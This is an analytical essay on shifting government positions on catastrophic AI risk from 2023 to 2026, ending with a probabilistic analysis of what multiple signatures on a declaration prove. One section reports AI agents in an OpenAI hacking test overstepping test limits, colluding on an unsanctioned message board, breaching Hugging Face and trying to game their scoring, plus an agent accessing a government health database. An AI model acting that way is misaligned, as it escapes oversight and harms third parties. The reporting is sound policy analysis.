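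Loss of control also stayed on the list of risks. Ten days after dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name, Kyle told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. He cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, so on this point he relied on outside scientists rather than on his own institute's tests.

The institute's work changed much less than its name. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, about the same as before the renaming. By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control and includes results from simplified tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. The institute still lists alignment and control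 among its research areas (AISI). Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) notes that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, and describes three years of building expertise under both Conservative and Labour governments.

The American renaming came with a greater change of purpose. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would assess rival countries' models and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its tests would focus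 on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Focusing on "demonstrable" risks gives low priority to dangers nobody has yet observed, such as a model permanently escaping human control.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a move from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao is right about the centre's stated aims, but the centre also expanded its testing programme. In May 2026 it agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated the old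 institute's agreements to fit its new instructions.

The American government has since renamed the centre again. The web page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in nearly the same words as Lutnick's 2025 statement, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The listed duties give little evidence that the government stopped worrying about AI in 2025 or that it later came to expect superintelligence, though the names alone might suggest both.

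### A partial return in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model with apparently powerful hacking abilities, so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Trump's officials soon prepared an executive order on advanced AI. The White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

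The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a process with three main steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

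Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. After lobbying, officials reportedly shortened the period from the 90 days in an earlier version (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

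Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. According to the company, officials believed they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

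Some of this may have been a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Department of War had already labelled a "supply chain risk" and was facing in court. But officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after deciding that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Concern about hacking explains both the restrictions and the delay, whereas a feud with Anthropic does not explain the delay.

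The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the framework had become a licensing system that was voluntary "in name only". It quotes a definition of the models concerned as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", the exact words the Bletchley Declaration uses to define frontier AI. Some of the vocabulary of 2023 therefore survived the revocation of Biden's order, but the word "catastrophic" did not. Trump's June order refers only to "new national security considerations" and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so it is at most a borderline endorsement of the view that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

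The administration did not return to global agreements either. Chatham House noted in July that the administration prefers deals with individual countries to collective decisions, and at the Security Council in September it again rejected international controls. The June restrictions also made it harder for other governments to judge the danger for themselves. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

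### Party politics, costs or fashion?

Party politics is the simplest explanation for why Trump revoked his Democratic predecessor's AI order in January 2025. He did so within hours of taking office and gave no new evidence about the risk. Party politics explains much less of what followed, because Trump himself restricted frontier models 17 months later.

The change of government is also a poor explanation for the change in Britain's language. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful AI, which Ritchie and colleagues noted it had yet to deliver. Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute seven months after that election but less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests they were paying more attention to Washington than to their party's promises, though the Paris and Munich meetings were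 the same week and may have set the date.

A government can also reverse a policy because it has changed its mind about the cost and not about the danger. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the danger that a rule would remove, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if:

p × r × L > C

Two presidents can agree about the risk and still disagree about the rule. Suppose both put p at 1 percent, r at 10 percent and L at $10 trillion. Both then value the rule at 0.01 × 0.10 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. A president who expects it to cost $5 billion will adopt it, and one who expects it to cost $50 billion, in slower growth and ground lost to China, will reject it.

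Vance's speech fits this account well, since nearly all his arguments were about the costs of safety rules. So does the June order, because a month of early access is a much smaller burden on companies than a licence. The account explains less well why the warnings stopped. The Bletchley Declaration created no obligations, so a government that still believed in the danger could have kept saying so with little consequence. The administration might have kept quiet if it thought warnings would encourage foreign regulation, one of its main complaints.

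Diplomatic fashion and the host's agenda seem to have influenced joint statements more than they influenced the testers' work. In Paris, 22 of the Bletchley countries signed a statement that did not mention catastrophe, as would be expected if the subject was a fashion that governments dropped at about the same time, whatever their politics. But the British institute kept its staff and went on studying loss of control, work that would probably have ended if the concern had only been a passing fashion.

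The American return in June 2026 looks more like a response to evidence than any other episode. It came after a model with specific abilities appeared, and officials extended the restrictions to a second company when they judged its model to be similar.

### What silence tells us

This test applies to silence as well as to warnings. The American warnings disappeared with the president who issued them, which suggests that they depended on politics as well as evidence. The silence that followed depended on politics too. If a Democratic administration would have kept issuing warnings in 2025 after seeing the same test results, Trump's silence is almost no evidence of whether the models were safe.

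A government's silence about catastrophic AI risk is reassuring only if the government looked for the danger and would have spoken up if it had found it. The House of Lords committee that called fears of extinction exaggerated in 2024 came fairly close to meeting that standard. Trump's order of January 2025 and Vance's speech cite no tests or inquiries.

The restrictions of June 2026 deserve more weight as evidence than the warnings of 2023 or the silence of 2025, because they went against the administration's preferences. Officials who had spent more than a year attacking AI regulation took an American company's products off the market. They would have been much less likely to do so if they had thought the models harmless, even allowing for their dislike of Anthropic. But they were alarmed about hacking, so their decision is little evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. Their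 method for measuring the danger is classified, so other governments must either trust their assessment or run their own tests.

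## Were the endorsements of autumn 2026 a response to events or to briefings?

Governments issued three joint texts on frontier AI between September and November 2026. The leaders who signed the first cited both recent incidents and the warnings of scientists and executives. The Norwegian prime minister gave the clearest account of what prompted the effort, pointing to the warnings of three company heads. But executives had also warned of extinction in 2023, and Norway started no such effort then, so the incidents probably made the 2026 warnings easier to believe.

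### A dinner in Rovaniemi

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories write that rapid development "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They make three requests:

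1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

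The leaders described a smaller danger than the Bletchley signatories had, with no mention of catastrophe, weapons or extinction, but they stated it more firmly. The Bletchley signatories had written only of a "potential" for harm. According to Perspektif, Stubb went further in an interview with Politico, raising biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal attacks with AI-directed weapons. If he wanted many signatures quickly, he had a reason to keep the shared text milder than his own views.

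Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), a report from the Norwegian news agency NTB, traces the idea to a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, only a week before the launch. The official subject of the dinner was the Arctic, but Støre and Stubb agreed there to lead the effort, and hectic phone calls followed. The day before the launch, Støre was on his way to see the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, whose name was on the list when it came out. Støre also said that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had welcomed the plan.

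It is much less clear who wrote the text. Stubb's office named no drafters or advisers when it published the call. Phrases such as "capability thresholds" and "qualified evaluators" come from people who test AI models, but they are weaker evidence of an expert drafter than the word "alignment" was in 2023. Ministers had already used "thresholds" at Seoul, and any foreign ministry could have taken the term from there.

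Five days before the launch, Støre told NTB that he found it very thought-provoking that the leaders of the three biggest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. He argued that governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), the warnings had prompted him to call colleagues abroad. He was responding to public statements, not to private briefings like those OpenAI and Anthropic had given British officials in 2023.

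Støre was taking his cue from AI executives. His comparison with weapons is imperfect, because admitting a loss of control can advertise an AI model but would hardly sell a weapon. But the executives were now asking for the whole field to slow down, which could cost them more than a warning would. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown with the full support of Sam Altman of OpenAI. The motive for even that request is unclear, because a company that is already ahead might like everyone to slow down at once.

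Støre did not cite any assessment by Norwegian officials. Three weeks after the launch, his government was still working on an AI safety strategy (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). Officials may have studied the danger without publishing anything, and governments often announce a position before they finish a strategy. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, defended the call by saying that a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier. He meant this as an argument for regulation, but it also helps explain why Norway would rely on what those companies said.

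The Finnish president's office gave the warnings similar weight. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the press release it issued with the call, cites researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies. It adds that Guterres considers uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity, along with climate change and inequality. The press release does not give the recent incidents as a reason, although the call itself mentions them before the warnings.

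### What the AI agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of the safeguards from its public products turned off. Agents are AI systems that use software tools and carry out long series of actions towards a goal. The agents went beyond the limits of the test, communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

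OpenAI says it stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, linked them to the break-in on 20 July, and announced the link on 21 July after informing Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published a review on 26 August. According to Perspektif, they found that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to cheat by learning how their tests were automatically scored. Some risked failing their own tasks to pass information to others. The reviewers cautioned that they had covered a limited period and could not trace everything the agents did.

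The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the other case on 23 September, while in New York. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

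Neither incident was a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that a leading company could temporarily lose control of its agents. British officials had thought the systems of 2023 could not cause such a loss of control. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over people, since these agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score. The call's phrase "serious risks" therefore fits the incidents better than "catastrophic" would have.

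In both cases governments depended on others to learn what had happened, so even the events reached ministers partly as company reports. OpenAI revealed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the Australian government heard about the breach of its database months late. But an incident is easier to check than a forecast. Hugging Face and the Australian government could each check their own records, and OpenAI had little to gain from a false confession.

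The timing fits the warnings better than the incidents. Støre and Stubb agreed to act nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but only days after new warnings from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, and over 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow down. The diplomatic calendar could also explain the delay, because the General Assembly was the obvious place to collect signatures, whatever had caused the concern. The executives may also have been reacting to the incidents, in which case the events influenced governments through the experts.

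### Who signed, and in what order

Counts of the signatories differ partly because Finland appears on the list twice. The 22 leaders at the launch included Finland's president and prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, so they represented 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc and *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) both reported 21. The simplest explanation is that both counts left out von der Leyen and included Finland twice, although another country may have joined overnight.

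| Date, 2026 | Signatories | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, with the European Commission | 20 |
| 22 September | No new country named | 20 or 21 |
| 23 September | France joins | At least 21 |
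| 25 September | Further countries on the Norwegian government's updated list | 26 |

Regional ties had a clear effect. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries (75 percent) signed at the launch, all but Sweden and Lithuania, compared with 14 of the other 185 members of the United Nations (about 8 percent). Neighbouring governments may share a view of the danger, but they are also the ones Støre and Stubb know best and probably telephoned early. Older ties may also have helped outside the region. Norway and Canada had agreed in March to explore working together on frontier models and safety, according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026).

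The list differed from Bletchley's. Ten of the 20 countries, including Norway and Finland, had signed neither the Bletchley text nor the Seoul one in their own names. Four of the ten are members of the EU, which had endorsed both, so the entirely new countries were Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. Of the 30 countries that had given the earlier warnings, 20 were not on the list at the launch.

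Those governments' absence is weak evidence of whether they still believed the warnings. Britain did not sign, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reports. He may have preferred his own plan to joining someone else's. In November Britain agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The United States and China also stayed out, as did Italy, Poland, Japan and India in the first days. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's member states.

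As at Bletchley, the order of signing is weak evidence of whether governments copied one another, because most of the 26 countries appeared on the list on the same day and the rest joined within four days. The dates don't distinguish a government that received the text on 19 September and needed a few days to approve it from one that waited to see who else had signed. France joined on the day its foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, so the diplomatic calendar probably influenced its timing.

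### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council met on 23 September, two days after the call was launched, so the call cannot have been a response to the briefings given there. France, which held the rotating presidency, convened the meeting. It was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. He proposed narrow agreements that every state could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as shared tests and a system for notifying states of serious incidents. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them aligned, monitored and safe, and that laboratories in San Francisco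 should not make the most important decisions alone. Yoshua Bengio, the only invited speaker who did not run a company, said "the dangers are real and imminent". According to Xinhua, he warned that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He also named the concentration of power as a major threat.

The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue, ran Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked. Despite the attack, he warned against stories based on fear and said that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. He saw the main danger as a few companies and countries holding powerful AI while everyone else went without. He proposed more openness, including mandatory sharing of complete records of what agents do. Openness is also Hugging Face's business, so he had a commercial interest too, though it differed from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The Council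 therefore heard disagreement about how to describe the danger, although all four speakers wanted more international cooperation.

The governments seem to have arrived with their positions already settled. France argued that AI was making knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The argument is reasonable, but France also needed it to hold the meeting, since the Council deals with threats to international peace. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. Yet the two countries reached a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which suggests that the Americans objected more to global institutions than to the idea that AI incidents could be dangerous.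 Britain had not signed the call, but its plan for a global agreement put it closer to France than to the United States.

### Why 128 mentions are not 128 warnings

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to UN figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report, says that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the wider week of meetings, up from three in 2017. The two counts probably cover different sets of speeches.

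Both figures count delegations that mentioned AI, not governments that fear a catastrophe. The UN described the main themes as control, accountability and fair access, and a leader who asked only for cheaper access to AI would be counted without having warned of any danger. Even if every country that signed the call mentioned AI in its speech, about 100 of the delegations that mentioned it had not signed. The earlier figure is from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the increase could have happened in 2023 or 2024, so it cannot show how the incidents of 2026 affected official opinion.

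### From New York to Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and governments and companies signed the same text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists meetings, declarations and promises as its groundwork: the G7's Hiroshima process, the promises companies made at Seoul, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. The signatories did not cite the international scientific report or any institute's test results, but they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of future evaluations in a standard format, which would give other governments more evidence to examine for themselves.

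The Paris signatories were more specific about the danger than the leaders in New York had been, but in places they asked less of companies.

| | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "serious risks to safety and security" | Misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "loss of control" |
| Reasons given | Recent incidents, and warnings from scientists and executives | Earlier meetings and declarations, and the global reach of the models |
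| Outside testing | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers will build ways to stop models, including during training |
| International body | States should explore a new institution | Participants will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |

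Companies may have asked for the softer wording on testing, since they signed the second text and not the first, but there is no public record of the negotiations. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also noted that the declaration set no shared limits on risk. The wording supports much of CeSIA's complaint, because a developer could decline most outside evaluations by arguing that they were not "appropriate". The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is more definite.

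The Paris Call added few governments. All six on the list published that day by the Prime Minister of Canada had already signed the Call for Control. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also listed nine companies instead of ten, omitting Sakana AI. The French and Dutch texts call for urgent results in "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian text. These small differences suggest that officials were still adjusting both the text and the list around the time of the announcement.

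The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed four months after agents built by one had broken into the other. They had the most direct experience of the problem, though signing is also good publicity for a company after a recent serious accident.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres and the government of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety, which produced the Bridgetown Call. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had announced the meeting only on 31 October. According to Global Issues, the aim was to narrow the gap between the growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. This gives smaller states a practical reason to take part, because a government that wants help with expertise can support such an effort whether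 it thinks a catastrophe likely or remote. Barbados Today marked the summit with a less solemn editorial, *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), whose title refers to the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

### How 2026 differs from 2023

A common shock is a better explanation in 2026 than it was in 2023. In the July incident a company lost control of its systems, and every government could read about it, whereas the release of ChatGPT had shown only that AI was advancing. But 20 countries adopted one text on one day, after two leaders had spent a week on the telephone. Governments reacting separately should have responded at different times and in their own words. Diplomacy explains the shared text and timing, though the shock may explain why governments were willing to listen.

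There is also more sign of learning. The signatories cited events that had happened, and outside researchers had published a detailed account of the most important one. In February 2025 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a summit whose joint statement left out catastrophic risk. By November 2026 he was warning of "real risks to our collective security" and sponsoring a text about loss of control. Neither an election nor a new host can explain that change. New evidence could, and so could the wish to lead on a subject that had become prominent again. Officials may have learned less carefully than they ideally would have. A single vivid incident is the kind of evidence that made Latin American officials overconfident about Chile's pensions, and the call cites none of the reviewers' findings.

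Australia may have had the best evidence of its own. Albanese signed the call two days before he told the public about the health database. If he already knew about it when he signed, he knew an AI agent had got into his government's systems and did not need an executive to tell him this was possible.

A wish to follow the great powers explains the endorsements of 2026 less well than those of 2023. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit with American support, so signing pleased two important allies. In 2026 the invitation came from two small countries without a leading AI company, and the American government openly opposed the kind of international institution the signatories wanted to explore. Signing carried some risk of annoying Washington, so courtesy alone is a less convincing motive. Governments may still have been copying their neighbours or returning a favour to Støre and Stubb, and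 the high share of Nordic and Baltic signatories is consistent with both.

The evidence for cue-taking is the most direct, but it comes mainly from Støre. Rishi Sunak had said in 2023 that the pioneers of AI were warning us, and Støre gave much the same reason three years later. There is no comparable account of why most of the other signatories joined. Some may have followed the same three company heads as Støre, and others may have trusted his judgment when he telephoned, in which case they took their cue from those executives indirectly.

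## How much evidence does each extra government add?

A twenty-ninth government's signature on a warning can be good evidence or almost none, depending on how that government decided to sign. The likelihood ratio, used earlier to weigh Sunak's job at Anthropic, can also measure the strength of this evidence. It is the probability that the government would sign if the risk is serious, divided by the probability that it would sign if the risk is not serious. A ratio of 1 means the signature is no evidence either way.

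The Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories, counting the EU. Suppose each was 80 percent likely to sign if the risk was serious and 60 percent likely if it was not. Nobody has measured these probabilities. They and the others below are illustrative, and can show which assumptions matter but not how dangerous AI is.

### Independent signatures and copied ones

With these numbers, one signature has a ratio of 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, which is weak evidence. If all 29 governments judged the question independently, the ratios multiply:

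(0.80/0.60)²⁹ ≈ 4,200

Twenty-nine mediocre judges would raise someone's estimate of the chance that the risk was serious from 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 99.8 percent (odds of about 467 to 1).

Now suppose 28 of the signatories would sign whatever Britain signed. The signatures then reflect only one judgment, so the ratio is 1.33 and the same person should move from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

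The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained the difference in a paper on how laypeople can choose between experts (Goldman (2001), *Experts*). Once a leader has signed, a follower's signature has its own likelihood ratio:

P(follower signs | leader signed, risk serious) / P(follower signs | leader signed, risk not serious)

A blind follower signs whether the statement is correct or mistaken, so its ratio is 1/1 and its signature adds no evidence. Goldman showed that the same is true of some followers who are not blind. If a government joins 40 percent of Britain's statements, and is no more likely to join the correct ones than the mistaken ones, its ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Its signature adds no evidence to Britain's, even though its frequent refusals might make it look independent.

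A follower's signature adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to sign when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. If those chances are 80 and 70 percent, the signature has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may have reached its view separately, as when two laboratories run their own experiments. Or it may have listened to the leader's reasons, looked for flaws and found none that held up. By this standard, a government added evidence if its officials read the British papers of October 2023 critically before signing, even though Britain had supplied all the material.

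Governments may not be independent of each other even if nobody has found a link between them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that independence could be the default assumption, but Goldman rejected this because people working on the same subject so often learn from the same expert. This fits frontier AI, where governments that have never discussed the danger with each other may all have consulted Yoshua Bengio.

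### Signing out of courtesy

Governments can also decide separately and still tell us very little, because they may sign to please the host. Suppose that each signatory has a 90 percent chance of signing out of courtesy, whatever it thinks, and otherwise decides on the merits as before. Its chance of signing is then:

- if the risk is serious, 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98
- if the risk is not serious, 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.96

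One signature has a ratio of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. Twenty-nine of them, with no copying at all, give:

(0.98/0.96)²⁹ ≈ 1.8

The person who began at 10 percent would now reach 17 percent instead of 99.8 percent. On average, only about three of the 29 governments would have decided on the merits. If outsiders knew which three, those signatures alone would have a combined ratio of 2.4. The combined ratio for all 29 is lower because outsiders can't tell which governments those are.

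| Chance of signing out of courtesy | Signs if risk is serious | Signs if risk is not serious | Ratio for one signature | Ratio for 29 independent signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 4,200 |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 30 |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 1.002 | 1.06 |

The result depends most on the probability that a government would sign even if the risk were not serious. In the 90 percent row, raising the chance of signing a true warning from 98 to 100 percent would increase the combined ratio only from 1.8 to 3.3. Lowering the chance of signing a false warning from 96 to 80 percent would increase it to about 360. When weighing a real declaration, it is therefore more useful to ask what would have made the signatories refuse than whether they were worried.

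Every country at Bletchley signed, which is a clue to which row is closest to the truth. If the risk was serious and each of the 29 judged independently, with an 80 percent chance of signing, the chance that all would sign was 0.80²⁹, or about 1 in 650. That chance rises to 56 percent if each had a 90 percent chance of signing out of courtesy and otherwise judged for itself, and to 80 percent if all copied one government. Courtesy or copying therefore explains the unanimity much better than separate judgments do.

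This makes a surprisingly large difference. Imagine someone who is 90 percent sure that the governments judged independently and gives courtesy and copying 5 percent each. The combined ratio has to average the probability of 29 signatures over all three accounts:

- if the risk is serious, 0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.05 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.069
- if the risk is not serious, 0.90 × 0.0000004 + 0.05 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.045

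The ratio is about 1.5. The figure of 4,200 has almost no influence, although this person began by believing the account that produces it.

This argument would fail if each government, judging alone, had been almost certain to recognise a serious risk (say, 99 percent likely instead of 80), because unanimity would then be unsurprising. Few governments had the specialists to be that reliable in 2023. Unanimity also has innocent explanations. Negotiators revise a text until everyone present can accept it, and Britain may not have invited governments that were likely to object.

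### What a refusal would mean

In this example, a refusal is stronger evidence than a signature. A government that decides on the merits refuses 20 percent of the time if the risk is serious and 40 percent if it is not, so a refusal halves the odds that the risk is serious. Courtesy lowers the refusal rates to 2 and 4 percent, but their ratio is still 0.5.

Courtesy makes a refusal count for more relative to a signature, because a government that refuses despite the embarrassment has presumably thought about the risk. Without courtesy, three signatures outweigh one refusal. At 90 percent courtesy, it takes 34. At that level, if 28 governments had signed at Bletchley and one had refused, the overall ratio would have been about 0.9, slight evidence that the risk was not serious.

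However, this assumes that governments refuse only because they doubt the danger. Suppose that 5 percent of governments would refuse for some unrelated political reason, and that the rest behave as before. The ratio for a refusal becomes:

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.069/0.088 ≈ 0.78

A refusal now lowers the odds by about a fifth rather than a half. If 20 percent would refuse for political reasons, the ratio is 0.93 and a refusal is hardly evidence. A signature is equally strong evidence in each case, because political refusals are equally common whether or not the risk is serious.

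Most actual refusals, such as the American and British ones in Paris, seem to have been political. The ratio of 0.5 would apply only if a government was generally willing to sign such texts and refused this one because it disagreed with the warning. The refusal would be stronger evidence if the government also published its reasons.

### From Condorcet to the effective number

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that many judges can be better than one. He considered a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If the members judge independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, if 29 members are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 86 percent of the time.

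The theorem requires independence, which members can lose without influencing one another. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of witness reports. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other can all be misled by the same witness, and adding jurors who hear the same testimony cannot correct the error. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that members of juries and many expert panels normally share evidence in this way.

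In *The Law of Other States* (2006), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein applied the theorem to governments when they asked whether courts should take account of other countries' laws. They said it applies only if the states are relevantly similar, base their judgments on private information, and are not mimicking one another. Catastrophic AI risk meets the similarity condition better than most laws do, since a model that can help someone make a weapon in Chile can do so in Rwanda. The private information condition is harder to meet, because most of the governments at Bletchley had little information of their own.

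Between full independence and complete copying, it helps to ask how many independent judges a group is worth. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked this out for sources whose errors are correlated (Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*). Suppose that n governments each estimate the size of the risk, that each estimate has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n estimates has an error variance of:

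σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judgments from 29 signatories is about 4.4 if the correlation ρ is 0.2, and about 1.9 if ρ is 0.5. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many governments join. When ρ is 0.2, the limit is 5, so if all 193 members of the United Nations had signed, they would have counted as 4.9 independent judgments, only about 0.5 more than the 29 did.

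The combined evidence is roughly the ratio for one signature raised to the power of the effective number. With no courtesy, 1.33 to the power of 4.4 is about 3.5, and 1.33 to the power of 1.9 is about 1.7. These results are approximate because the formula for the effective number is meant for numerical estimates, and a signature is a yes or a no. The beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no choices, gives about 8 and 2.5. By either method, even a modest correlation removes nearly all of the 4,200.

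Nobody knows the real value of ρ for governments. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu modelled why judges agree and found that the most important reason was correlation among the cues they rely on. The cues available to a minister in 2023 included statements by a few company heads, the opinions of some eminent scientists, and Britain's summaries of both, so the correlation was probably high.

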